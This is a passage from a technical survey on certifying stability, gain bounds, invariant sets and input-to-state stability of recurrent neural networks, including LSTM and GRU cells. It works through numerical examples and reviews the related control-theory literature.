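$$v_1 = -\frac{0.13}{z - 0.98}\,w_1 + \frac{0.21}{z - 0.92}\,w_2 + u_1, \qquad v_2 = -\frac{0.3}{z - 0.97}\,w_1 - \frac{0.1}{z - 0.91}\,w_2 + u_2 .$$

The output is $w_1$. A factor $1/(z - a)$ represents a memory that multiplies its content by $a$ at each step and adds the new value, so at $a = 0.98$ half the content remains after 34 steps. The comparison method unrolls $N + 1$ steps into one large step and applies static constraints to it. The table gives the certified gain relative to the zero solution and the average solving time at $N = 3$.

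| Activation and method | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ | Time at $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in [0,1], dynamic IQC | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 | 0.76 s |
| Slope in [0,1], unrolled | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 | 0.50 s |
| ReLU, dynamic IQC | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 | 1.34 s |
| ReLU, unrolled | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 | 0.79 s |

One step of memory reduces the bound for slope-restricted activations by a factor of eight, much more than unrolling does. The bound stops improving at 1.698 because it has reached the worst case. With $\phi(x) = x$, the system is linear and amplifies a sinusoidal input with a period of about 17 steps by a factor of 1.698, so no valid method could certify a smaller bound for this class of activations.

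The ReLU bound is also nearly tight. A single pulse of size 1 into neuron 1 produces an output of 1. After that, both activations receive negative inputs and stay off. The true gain is therefore at least 1, and the bound of 1.136 is at most 14% too high.

An example of this size does not show whether the method is practical for trained networks. For a firing-rate network with 340 neurons, a direct implementation with $N = 3$ has an augmented state of 2,380 entries, so $P$ alone has 2.8 million unknowns, compared with 57,970 at $N = 0$. The example's weights were also not trained, and its slow memories may make information from earlier steps unusually useful. The improvement could be much smaller in a network that retains information for only a few steps.

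### Whether a long enough filter always succeeds

For a single activation, increasing $N$ eventually gives the full benefit of time-invariant multipliers. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018) shows that a sufficiently long finite filter can replace any multiplier in the discrete-time class, including those with infinite memory. It also points out that no wider class of multipliers of this type keeps the constraint valid for all monotone functions.

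When the linear part is time-invariant, time-varying multipliers do not help either. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Su, Seiler and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a suitable time-varying multiplier exists, so does a time-invariant one. The time-varying class also fully describes monotone functions up to limits: any pair of finite-energy sequences that satisfies all its inequalities can be approximated arbitrarily closely by the input and output of a monotone function.

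These results made it plausible that every stable system passes the test. Carrasco had conjectured that if no suitable multiplier exists, some slope-restricted activation makes the loop unstable. In *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators*, Khong and Su (2020) proved a related continuous-time result, but only for a larger class of nonlinear components that may have memory.

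Kharitenko (2026) disproved the conjecture in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*. A finite-horizon counterexample from ChatGPT 5.5 helped motivate the work. Kharitenko developed a new test based on copositive matrices and used it to prove the stability of a system for which no Zames–Falb multiplier works.

Even when the inequalities describe the activation completely, the test can be incomplete because the S-procedure combines them into one weighted sum. Su and colleagues had identified this step as the main obstacle to proving the conjecture, since the known result that combining them loses nothing covers only finitely many constraints. So even with a single activation and unlimited memory, failing to find a multiplier does not prove that a network is unstable.

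### Why the inequalities fail for differences

To certify contraction or incremental gain, the constraints must hold for differences between two trajectories. The inequality between neurons does not. With ReLU, let the input of neuron 1 move from −2 to 0 and that of neuron 2 from 0 to 1. The input changes are 2 and 1 and the output changes are 0 and 1, so

$$(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)(\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2) = (2 - 1)(0 - 1) = -1 .$$

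Neuron 1 had the larger change in input but the smaller change in output, because it started in the flat part of the ReLU. The change in a neuron's output depends on where the neuron starts, and different neurons start in different places. Revay and colleagues give this reason for restricting the multipliers of recurrent equilibrium networks to diagonal matrices.

More generally, let $v^*_{i,t}$ be the activation input of neuron $i$ along a reference trajectory. A deviation $\delta$ from it passes through the function

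$$\phi_{i,t}(\delta) = \phi(v^*_{i,t} + \delta) - \phi(v^*_{i,t}).$$

If the reference is the zero solution, all these functions equal $\phi$ and every inequality above applies. If it is a nonzero equilibrium, the functions differ between neurons but not over time, so in general only the inequalities that compare a neuron with itself at different times still hold. If the reference moves, the functions also change over time, and only the diagonal constraints remain.

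Trained networks usually have biases, so their equilibrium is often nonzero. When it is, we cannot in general use the inequalities between neurons or the additional ones for ReLU, even to prove that the network settles at that equilibrium.

### An error in Lipschitz bounds for feedforward networks

The same mistake affected LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in three variants. In the most accurate one, they added multipliers between pairs of neurons to the diagonal multipliers, wrongly assuming that the added multipliers were valid for differences.

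Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, refuted this variant with a network of two tanh neurons,

$$f(x) = -\tanh(-x - 1) + \tanh(-x + 1) - 0.5,$$

which approximates the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Its true Lipschitz constant is about 0.93, but the variant certifies every positive number, however small. When $x$ changes, both activation inputs change by the same amount, so $\Delta v_1 = \Delta v_2$. The invalid constraint then becomes $-(\Delta w_1 - \Delta w_2)^2 \ge 0$, which is possible only if both outputs also change by the same amount. The output weights are −1 and 1, so these changes would cancel and $f$ would be constant.

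Pauli and colleagues corrected the theorem by requiring a diagonal multiplier, but *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still allows multipliers that couple neurons, and only its sparsest setting is diagonal. More recently, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* states LipSDP with diagonal multipliers, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) gives the counterexamples as its reason for using them. An invalid bound looks the same as a very good one, so anyone who runs an older implementation should check which multipliers it allows.

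### What dynamic multipliers still guarantee

Kulkarni and Safonov proved that, for recurrent systems, dynamic multipliers do not generally preserve the incremental positivity of monotone functions. Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, note the irony that Zames had argued for a definition of stability that rules out critical sensitivity to small input changes, yet the definition in his paper with Falb does not require this. *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) and *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems* (2025) contain similar warnings.

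Heath and colleagues discuss a system that has a certified finite gain but is not contracting, because it can settle into at least two different cycles under the same periodic input. With a different activation, the response can repeat at a multiple of the input's period. A discrete-time example apparently responds chaotically to a periodic input.

They also show that when the input is a constant plus noise, such a certificate bounds the average power of the output, measured around its steady value, in proportion to the power of the noise. It also guarantees that each constant input leads to a single steady output. Both results require a multiplier that does not rely on the activation being odd, because a shifted tanh is not odd.

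For periodic inputs, Altshuller found a subclass of multipliers that guarantees a unique attracting response with the same period as the input. However, Heath and colleagues prove that suitable multipliers exist for all periods only if the circle criterion, which uses a constant multiplier, already proves incremental stability. Dynamic multipliers of this type can therefore help when the period is known, but not when the guarantee must cover every period.

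Another way to recover incremental stability is to restrict the linear part. *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems* (Drummond, Guiver and Turner, 2025) proves incremental stability for systems whose linear part maps nonnegative inputs to nonnegative outputs, provided the activation satisfies an incremental gain bound. Kalman's conjecture is also true for these systems. The two-neuron network is outside this class because neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2.

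### Learning the constraint during training

Instead of using dynamic filters or fixing a multiplier in advance, Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design*, select among static incremental constraints during training. These constraints remain valid for contraction.

The application is an observer in which a neural network models an unknown part of the plant. The multiplier limits how strongly the network may respond to changes in different directions. A strict limit allows fast contraction but may prevent the network from fitting the data. If designers choose the multiplier before training, they must make this trade-off without knowing which limits would let the network fit the data.

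Before training, the method uses an SDP solver to compute certificates for a range of contraction rates. Each certificate contains a Lyapunov matrix, a multiplier and the information needed to recover the observer gain, which determines how strongly the observer corrects its estimate after each measurement. Because LMIs are convex, any weighted average of these certificates satisfies the LMI at the slowest rate in the range.

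Gradient descent can therefore adjust the weights of the average together with the network's parameters, without another SDP. The network satisfies the current multiplier by construction, so the observer contracts throughout training.

Virdis and colleagues computed 12 certificates for each of two families of multipliers. Learning both the multiplier and the observer gain gave a better approximation than fixing the multiplier. Because the plant was linear apart from the unknown part, the condition reduced to a single LMI. If the known dynamics are nonlinear, the matrix inequality must hold at every state. Even when those dynamics are polynomial, the SDP grows with their degree.

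## Invariant ellipsoids and other bounds on the hidden state

Gain bounds compare the network's responses to different inputs. Someone who must keep a tank from overflowing also needs to know which states the network can reach. An invariant set bounds these states. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that if the state is in the set and the input is admissible, the next state is also in the set. By induction, a state that starts in the set never leaves it.

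### The ellipsoid condition

Suppose that the input satisfies $|u_t| \le \bar u$ at every step, and take the ellipsoid of all $h$ with $h^\top P h \le 1$ as the candidate set. The S-procedure reduces the proof to one inequality,

$$h_{t+1}^\top P h_{t+1} \;\le\; \alpha\, h_t^\top P h_t + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{|u_t|^2}{\bar u^2}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1 .$$

The right side is a weighted average of two numbers that are at most 1, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid. *Robust Output Regulation with Ellipsoidal State and Input Constraints* (2026) uses the same weights for a linear control loop, but with a strict inequality. The next state is then in the interior of the ellipsoid, so a small enough further disturbance will not move it outside.

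For the network $h_{t+1} = \phi(Wh_t + u_t)$ with $\phi(0) = 0$, adding the slope constraint with a diagonal multiplier $Q$ gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha P & W^\top Q & 0 \\ QW & P - 2Q & Q \\ 0 & Q & -\frac{1-\alpha}{\bar u^2} I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The ellipsoid also attracts states that start outside it. With $V_t = h_t^\top P h_t$, the inequality implies $V_{t+1} - 1 \le \alpha(V_t - 1)$, so any excess over 1 shrinks to at most $\alpha$ times its value at each step. In continuous time, *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Ultimate Boundedness of Dynamical Systems* (2015) obtains an invariant and attractive ellipsoid by requiring $V$ to decrease whenever it exceeds the squared input bound. *A Basic Recurrent Neural Network Model* (2016) applies a similar argument to a recurrent network with a stable linear term, showing that a Lyapunov function decreases everywhere outside an ellipsoid.

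### Finding a small ellipsoid

The condition contains the product $\alpha P$, so it is an LMI only when $\alpha$ is fixed. The usual remedy is a line search, which solves the SDP for many values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and keeps the best result. *LMI-Net* (2026), which trains a neural network to output invariant ellipsoids for linear systems, instead fixes its scalar at 0.1.

The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det P}$, so minimising the convex function $-\log\det P$ gives the smallest volume. A user who cares about only one output, $c^\top h$, should minimise the extent in that direction instead. The largest value of $c^\top h$ in the ellipsoid is $\sqrt{c^\top P^{-1} c}$, and it is at most $\sqrt{s}$ if

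$$\begin{bmatrix} P & c \\ c^\top & s \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

Minimising $s$ subject to both matrix inequalities is again an SDP. The resulting ellipsoid may be very long in directions that do not affect the output.

Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints*, extend the ellipsoid condition to dynamic constraints. Their proof gives older inputs less weight, by a factor $\alpha$ per step, so the sum of constraint terms must stay nonnegative under the same weighting. They also bound the output directly with a second matrix inequality, so $P$ no longer has to be positive definite. For a linear system with two unknown constant parameters, this method certified a peak-to-peak gain of at most 60.61, and a search for bad inputs reached 59.41. An earlier method, which could not use the fact that the parameters are constant,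 gave a looser bound of 66.93. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) adapts this type of bound to controller design.

In another of their examples, two disturbances of at most 0.5 each act on a linear system with an unknown constant gain between −0.3 and 0.3. The certified ellipsoid has about 34 times the volume of the unit ball. The best ellipsoid from an earlier method, which required the constraints to hold at every step, has about 66 times the volume of the unit ball.

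### The two-neuron network and the effect of saturation

For the two-neuron network, the contraction argument behind the gain bound of 10.3 also gives an invariant ellipsoid. In the same norm, weighted by $P$ with rows (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), the state satisfies

$$|h_{t+1}|_P \le 0.851\,|h_t|_P + 1.183\,\bar u .$$

If $|h_t|_P$ is at most $1.183\,\bar u/(1 - 0.851) \approx 7.9\,\bar u$, it stays within that bound, and each coordinate of $h_t$ has magnitude at most about $8.7\,\bar u$.

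The LMI does better. For $\bar u = 0.1$ it holds with $\alpha = 0.81$, $Q = 3.65\,I$ and

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 3.74 & 2 \\ 2 & 3.74 \end{bmatrix},$$

which keeps each coordinate below 0.612, compared with 0.87 from the contraction factor. The line search matters: the best bound on both coordinates is $7.8\,\bar u$ for $\alpha = 0.7$, $6.1\,\bar u$ for $\alpha = 0.81$ and $7.0\,\bar u$ for $\alpha = 0.9$. For $\alpha \le 0.64$, the square of the best contraction factor, the LMI has no solution.

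If $\phi(x) = x$, the worst inputs drive a coordinate to about $3.2\,\bar u$, so the bound may be nearly twice as large as necessary. The slope constraint also holds for pairs of trajectories, so the same matrices imply that input changes of size $e$ move each coordinate by at most about $6.1e$. The bound is tighter here, since the switching inputs from the earlier sections reach $5e$ with ReLU. The certificate also lowers the upper bound on the peak-to-peak gain from 10.3 to 7.6.

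With tanh, however, the box of states whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1 is invariant for any input. The ellipsoid from the contraction factor gives a better bound on the coordinates only if $\bar u$ is below about 0.115, and the one from the LMI only if $\bar u$ is below about 0.165. Many networks receive inputs scaled to a range such as $[-1, 1]$, for which neither ellipsoid improves on the box.

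Feeding the box back through the network can shrink it. If both states lie between $-b$ and $b$, the next states lie between $-\tanh(1.3b + \bar u)$ and $\tanh(1.3b + \bar u)$. Repeating this for $\bar u = 0.1$ shrinks the box to about ±0.83. But the box never gets smaller than ±0.75, even without input, because interval bounds ignore the signs of the connections. The ellipsoid accounts for these signs and shrinks to a point as the input bound goes to zero.

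When a network's whole state is the output of a saturating activation, it already lies in a box set by the activation's range, so a bounding set is useful only if it is smaller than that box. ReLU neurons, integrators and the cell state of an LSTM have no such automatic bound and need a proof that they stay bounded. Boxes are often enough for LSTM cells and for some state-space models, whose states interact less directly.

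### Slope bounds that hold only inside the set

The state of the first section's network, $h_{t+1} = h_t - 0.5\tanh(h_t) + u_t$, grows to infinity under a constant input of 1, so no global certificate can bound it for all inputs. The state does stay bounded under small inputs, because tanh is steep near zero.

To prove this, suppose that $|h_t| \le 1$. On this interval $\tanh(h)/h$ is at least $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, so

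$$|h_{t+1}| \le (1 - 0.38)\,|h_t| + \bar u \le 0.62 + \bar u .$$

If $\bar u \le 0.38$, the next state is again between −1 and 1. For $\bar u = 0.38$, this interval is the smallest possible, since a constant input of that size makes the state converge to about 1.

The induction is sound as long as the initial state is in the interval. Each step applies the bound, which is valid only inside the interval, to the current state and concludes that the next state is also in the interval, so the argument is not circular.

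La Bella and colleagues use two matrix inequalities to find an invariant ellipsoid for systems without external input. The first ensures that $h^\top P h$ decreases, using a sector bound that holds only while each activation's input stays below a limit. The second keeps the ellipsoid inside the region where all the inputs stay below their limits. A suitable ellipsoid, possibly very small, exists exactly when the system linearised at the origin is stable.

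A proof of convergence to the origin can use the ratio $\tanh(v)/v$, which is at least 0.5 for $|v|$ below about 1.92. A contraction proof compares two trajectories, so it needs a bound on the slope of tanh, which is at least 0.5 only for $|v|$ below about 0.88. With the same lower bound of 0.5, the contraction proof therefore covers less than half the range of activation inputs.

*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues, 2025) uses such slope bounds for systems with disturbances. Its invariance condition has a scalar $\gamma$, which corresponds to $1/(1-\alpha)$ in the notation above. The search starts with slope bounds that hold everywhere and increases $\gamma$ in steps. If no value works, it narrows the slope range and starts again. Narrowing the range makes the matrix inequality easier to satisfy but shrinks the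 region where it applies. There may still be no solution if the disturbances are too large for the region that remains.

### Regions of attraction for control loops

The *region of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of initial states from which the system converges to it. When there are no disturbances, a regional certificate proves that its ellipsoid lies inside this region. For a controlled plant, this means the controller is guaranteed to bring the plant to the equilibrium from any initial state in the ellipsoid.

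Both groups tested their methods on a simulated chemical process in which a flow of base controls the pH of a solution. La Bella and colleagues modelled the process with a three-neuron echo state network, trained on flows between 14.35 and 16.35 mL/s. With an integrator, the closed loop had four states, and the global condition had no solution. The regional condition described above worked for networks of up to 50 neurons.

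A second condition relies on tanh(x) differing from x clipped at ±1 by at most 0.24|x|. It certified larger regions than the first but ran into numerical problems with more than three neurons. Under both conditions, stricter performance requirements led to smaller certified regions.

Ravasio and colleagues used a larger model of the process, with eight states and five tanh units, and allowed measurement errors of up to 0.01. Because the hidden state cannot be measured, their invariant set covers both the estimation error and the control error. They required the whole set to stay within the process limits of a flow between 11.2 and 17.2 and a pH between 5.94 and 9.13, so the certified set is at most 3.19 pH units wide.

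This requirement limited how much the target pH could change under the simple linear feedback. Ravasio and colleagues therefore added a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead and only has to bring the planned state into an invariant set by the end of the plan. The range of feasible changes grew with the planning horizon, and at 10 steps it was much larger than with the linear feedback. Each decision took 0.34 seconds on average, well within the sampling time of 15 seconds.

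The guarantees apply to the network model and carry over to the process only if the assumed disturbances cover the difference between the two. Ravasio and colleagues leave estimating disturbance bounds from data to future work.

### Polynomial certificates

An ellipsoid can be a poor fit for a region of attraction that is bent or has corners. Polynomial methods allow other shapes and can describe some activations exactly. For example, the ReLU constraints from the earlier sections, that $w$ and $w - v$ are nonnegative and their product is zero, hold only when $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. A set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities is called *semialgebraic*. To prove that a Lyapunov function decreases on such a set, one adds multiples of the constraints and writes the resulting polynomial as a sum of squares. Finding the squares is an SDP, because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly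 when it equals $z^\top M z$ for some positive semidefinite $M$, where $z$ is a vector of monomials.

In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) let the Lyapunov function depend on the activations as well as the state. For ReLU, even a quadratic function of this kind can have a different shape for each set of active neurons. Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so polynomial constraints can describe it only approximately. They propose replacing it during training with $cx/\sqrt{1 + (cx)^2}$, which is similar to tanh when $c = 1.171$ and can be described exactly by polynomial constraints with one extra variable.

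Their method also covers controllers that are recurrent equilibrium networks. It adds the controller's hidden state to the plant's state and treats the activations as additional control signals, so the remaining controller has no memory.

The standard regional procedure has two steps. The first finds a function $V$ that decreases throughout a chosen region, and the second finds the largest set $V \le \gamma$ inside that region. Trajectories cannot leave this set, because $V$ would have to increase. The first step does not take the size of the final set into account, so *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) adds semidefinite programs that enlarge it directly. The paper also covers the case where an invariant set is already known. Its invariance allows a wider choice of Lyapunov functions for testing whether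 the set belongs to the region of attraction.

Previous studies applied the basic method to networks of up to several hundred neurons. Higher polynomial degrees make the test less conservative, but the number of monomials grows quickly. With 50 variables, there are 1,326 monomials of degree at most two and 316,251 of degree at most four. A neural network can also represent the certificate. In *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a network to supply a norm that varies with the state, then verify it with a solver.

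### Tubes around a known trajectory

When the planned input is known in advance, simulating the network gives one exact trajectory, and only deviations from it need a bound. A *reachable tube* surrounds this trajectory with a ball at each time. The ball contains every state the system could reach from nearby initial states or with slightly different inputs.

Saturation, which made the ellipsoid around the origin uninformative, can make a tube very narrow. Suppose that along the simulated trajectory of the two-neuron tanh network, both activation inputs always have size at least 2. As long as deviations change them by no more than 0.5, the slopes are at most 0.181. Since the spectral norm of $W$ is 1.3, the radius $r_t$ of the tube in the ordinary norm then satisfies

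$$r_{t+1} \le 0.181\,(1.3\,r_t + e),$$

where $e$ bounds the input error. For $e = 0.1$ and equal initial states, the radius never exceeds 0.024. The activation inputs then change by at most 0.14, so the slope bound remains valid. The ellipsoid from the LMI, which holds around any trajectory, allows each coordinate to deviate by about 0.61.

In continuous time, the matrix measure of the Jacobian determines how fast the tube can widen or narrow. Interval arithmetic can enclose every entry of the Jacobian over a region around the trajectory, and a bound on the measure over all matrices in this enclosure gives the rate. Bullo and colleagues tighten the enclosure by moving from the known state $x^*$ to the other state $x$ one coordinate at a time. While coordinate $j$ changes, the later coordinates still have their known values, so column $j$ of the Jacobian needs intervals only for coordinates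 1 to $j$.

For example, let $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ with both coordinates in $[-1, 1]$ and $x^* = (0, 0)$. The ordinary derivatives, $x_2$ and $x_1$, both range over $[-1, 1]$. With the tighter method, the first derivative is 0 because $x_2$ is still fixed at 0, and only the second ranges over $[-1, 1]$.

The result applies only while both trajectories stay in the region used for the intervals, so the whole tube must fit inside that region. On a robot arm with four states, the tighter enclosure gave significantly narrower tubes than the ordinary interval Jacobian. Each tube is valid only for the trajectory it was computed around, so a new plan requires a new calculation. Solver-based verifiers can also compute bounds that change from step to step.

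## Stability conditions for LSTM and GRU networks

The certificates so far assume that each activation has a single input and a bounded slope. LSTM and GRU cells also multiply signals together, and the slopes of these products have no bound that holds for all states. As with regional certificates, the solution is to find a range that the state never leaves and bound the products inside it.

### How gates change the equations

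An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the cell state $c_t$ and the output vector $h_t$, which together form its hidden state:

$$c_{t+1} = f_t \circ c_t + i_t \circ g_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = o_t \circ \tanh(c_{t+1}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ all have the form $\sigma(Wu_t + Uh_t + b)$, each with its own weights. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ keeps them between 0 and 1. The candidate $g_t = \tanh(W_g u_t + U_g h_t + b_g)$ is the new content.

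A GRU has one state vector and two gates, $z_t$ and $f_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = z_t \circ h_t + (1 - z_t) \circ r_t, \qquad r_t = \tanh\big(W_r u_t + U_r (f_t \circ h_t) + b_r\big).$$

The Lurie form does not allow products such as $f_t \circ c_t$, in which both factors depend on the state. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, so a small change $\delta$ in the gate's input can change the product by up to $|c|\,\delta/4$, which is unbounded if $c$ is unbounded. When the cell state is 100, moving the forget gate from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the next cell state by 10.

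Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, point out another obstacle: Lurie–Postnikov Lyapunov functions are generally not well defined for products. These functions add the integral of each activation to a quadratic form, but a product has two inputs, so its integral generally depends on the path taken.

### Input-to-state stability and its incremental form

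Most results for gated cells concern *input-to-state stability* (ISS). With $x_t$ for the whole state, a system is ISS if

$$|x_t| \;\le\; \beta(|x_0|, t) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s<t} |u_s|\Big)$$

for every initial state and every admissible input sequence. The function $\gamma$ is of class $\mathcal K_\infty$: it is continuous, starts at $\gamma(0) = 0$ and increases without limit. The function $\beta$ is of class $\mathcal{KL}$: it is continuous, increases from zero with its first argument, and decreases to zero as $t$ grows. The first term is therefore the fading effect of the initial state, and the second is the lasting effect of the input.

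*Incremental ISS*, which the test of D'Amico and colleagues proves for simpler networks, requires the same of differences between two trajectories:

$$|x^a_t - x^b_t| \;\le\; \beta(|x^a_0 - x^b_0|, t) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s<t} |u^a_s - u^b_s|\Big).$$

The first section's bounds for the neuron $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5h_t + u_t)$ have this form, with $\beta(s,t) = 0.5^t s$ and $\gamma(s) = 2s$. The conditions below all guarantee exponential decay, which is more than incremental ISS requires, so they also imply contraction within the range of states they cover.

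Papers on gated cells usually add a term $\gamma_b(|b|)$ to the ISS bound, treating the candidate's bias as a constant input.

### From bounded gates to a two-by-two matrix

Suppose that every input lies between −1 and 1. The entries of $h_t$ do too, since each is a gate times a tanh. The argument of the forget gate then cannot exceed the largest row sum of absolute values in its weights and biases, so every entry of $f_t$ is at most

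$$\bar f = \sigma\big(\|[\,W_f \;\; U_f \;\; b_f\,]\|_\infty\big) < 1 .$$

The same argument gives bounds $\bar\imath$ and $\bar o$ for the other gates and, with tanh in place of $\sigma$, a bound $\bar g$ for the candidate. The cell state satisfies $|c_{t+1}| \le \bar f\,|c_t| + \bar\imath\,\bar g$ in each entry, so it never leaves the range

$$|c| \le \bar c = \frac{\bar\imath\,\bar g}{1 - \bar f}$$

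once inside it. This is true for any weights. A GRU state is even simpler to bound, because each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a tanh, and the range from −1 to 1 is therefore invariant. Both networks thus have bounded states whenever their inputs are bounded. The ISS conditions add only that the bound shrinks to zero along with the initial state, the inputs and the biases. Trained biases are rarely zero, so incremental ISS is usually the more useful property.

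To prove ISS for the LSTM, bound the candidate by $\|U_g\||h| + \|W_g\||u| + |b_g|$. Apart from the input and bias terms, the sizes of $c$ and $h$ then grow by at most the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} \bar f & \bar\imath\,\|U_g\| \\ \bar o\bar f & \bar o\,\bar\imath\,\|U_g\| \end{bmatrix}$$

at each step. The second row is $\bar o$ times the first, so the only nonzero eigenvalue is the sum of the diagonal, and the LSTM is ISS if

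$$\bar f + \bar o\,\bar\imath\,\|U_g\| < 1 .$$

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues derived this condition with the Euclidean norm, along with an incremental condition, in their work on predictive control. That work began with *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2019).

The incremental proof splits the difference between two products into $f^a \circ \Delta c + c^b \circ \Delta f$. In the second term, $c^b$ is at most $\bar c$ and $|\Delta f|$ is at most $\tfrac14\|U_f\||\Delta h|$. Treating the other products in the same way gives the matrix

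$$M = \begin{bmatrix} \bar f & \alpha \\ \bar o \bar f & \bar o\alpha + \tfrac14 \tanh(\bar c)\,\|U_o\| \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac14 \bar c\,\|U_f\| + \bar\imath\,\|U_g\| + \tfrac14 \bar g\,\|U_i\| .$$

The LSTM is incrementally ISS if the spectral radius of $M$ is below 1. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) extends the result to LSTMs with several layers.

For the GRU, Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove ISS if $\|U_r\|_\infty\,\bar f < 1$. Their incremental condition follows from splitting the difference into $z^a \circ \Delta h$, $(1 - z^a) \circ \Delta r$ and $\Delta z \circ (h^b - r^b)$. For a neuron whose gate has the value $z$, the difference shrinks if

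$$z + (1-z)\,\|U_r\|_\infty\big(\bar f + \tfrac14\|U_f\|_\infty\big) + \tfrac14 (1 + \bar r)\,\|U_z\|_\infty < 1 ,$$

where $\bar r$ bounds $r_t$ in the same way as $\bar g$ bounds the candidate of an LSTM. Subtracting $z$, dividing by $1 - z$ and inserting the worst case $z = \bar z$ gives

$$\|U_r\|_\infty\big(\bar f + \tfrac14\|U_f\|_\infty\big) + \frac{1 + \bar r}{4(1-\bar z)}\,\|U_z\|_\infty < 1 .$$

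This version of the condition applies when the state starts between −1 and 1. States that start outside this range enter it after finitely many steps, and the condition applies from then on. For a GRU with several layers, it is enough for each layer to satisfy the condition.

### One cell with explicit weights

Take an LSTM with a single unit, in which the gates and the candidate all have input weight 0.5, recurrent weight 0.35 and no bias. Then $\bar f = \bar\imath = \bar o = \sigma(0.85) \approx 0.70$, $\bar g \approx 0.69$ and $\bar c \approx 1.62$. The ISS condition holds, because $0.70 + 0.70^2 \times 0.35 \approx 0.87$. For the incremental condition, $\alpha \approx 0.45$ and

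$$M \approx \begin{bmatrix} 0.70 & 0.45 \\ 0.49 & 0.39 \end{bmatrix},$$

which has spectral radius 1.04, so the test fails.

*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) improves the test by using the bounds to compute tighter ones. The first pass assumed $|h|$ could be as large as 1, but the resulting bounds imply it is at most $\bar o \tanh(\bar c) \approx 0.65$. With this smaller range, the gate bounds fall to 0.67 and $\bar c$ to 1.28. The spectral radius drops to 0.97, so the cell passes the test. Further repetitions lower the radius to 0.95.

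In this example the repeated calculation finds the exact range of the cell state, since a constant input of 1 drives $c$ to the limiting bound of 1.20. The certified contraction factor is still loose, because each step multiplies differences by only about 0.73 near that steady state and about 0.59 near zero. Reducing a difference a hundredfold takes roughly 90 steps at the certified rate and 15 at a rate of 0.73.

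If we increase all four recurrent weights together, the original test starts to fail at about 0.32 and the repeated test at just under 0.39, but the resting state at zero input stays stable until the weights reach 2.

Yoshihara and colleagues applied the method to 20 LSTMs with random weights. After 20 repetitions, the spectral radius was 32% lower on average, and all 20 networks passed the test. They use the test to bound the *recovery time*, the number of steps until the output returns to within a set tolerance after a temporary input error. The bound depends only on the weights. Repetition made it much tighter for the random networks, but only slightly tighter for LSTMs trained on a two-tank system.

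### Other conditions for ISS

The first ISS condition from this group was stricter. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, use the Lyapunov function $|c|_1 + |h|_1$ and require

$$(1 + \bar o)\,\bar f < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (1 + \bar o)\,\bar\imath\,\|U_g\|_1 < 1 .$$

The one-unit cell fails the first inequality, with a value of 1.19. If the forget and output gates have equal bounds, each of their row sums must be below about 0.48. The inequality is this restrictive because the Lyapunov function gives $c$ and $h$ equal weight. Using $|c|_1 + w|h|_1$ with the best $w$ gives $\bar f + \bar o\,\bar\imath\,\|U_g\|_1 < 1$, which is the later condition in a different norm.

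De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, propose

$$\bar f + \bar\imath\,\|U_g\|_\infty < 1 .$$

They emphasise that the condition depends on fewer parameters, since it omits the output gate, and expect this to make training more stable. However, removing the factor $\bar o$, which is always below 1, makes the condition stricter for a given norm. A one-unit cell with recurrent weights of 0.5 satisfies the condition of Terzi and colleagues, with a value of 0.998, but fails this one, with a value of 1.10. The proof uses the infinity norm of the same two-by-two matrix as above. Using the spectral radius instead would restore $\bar o$.

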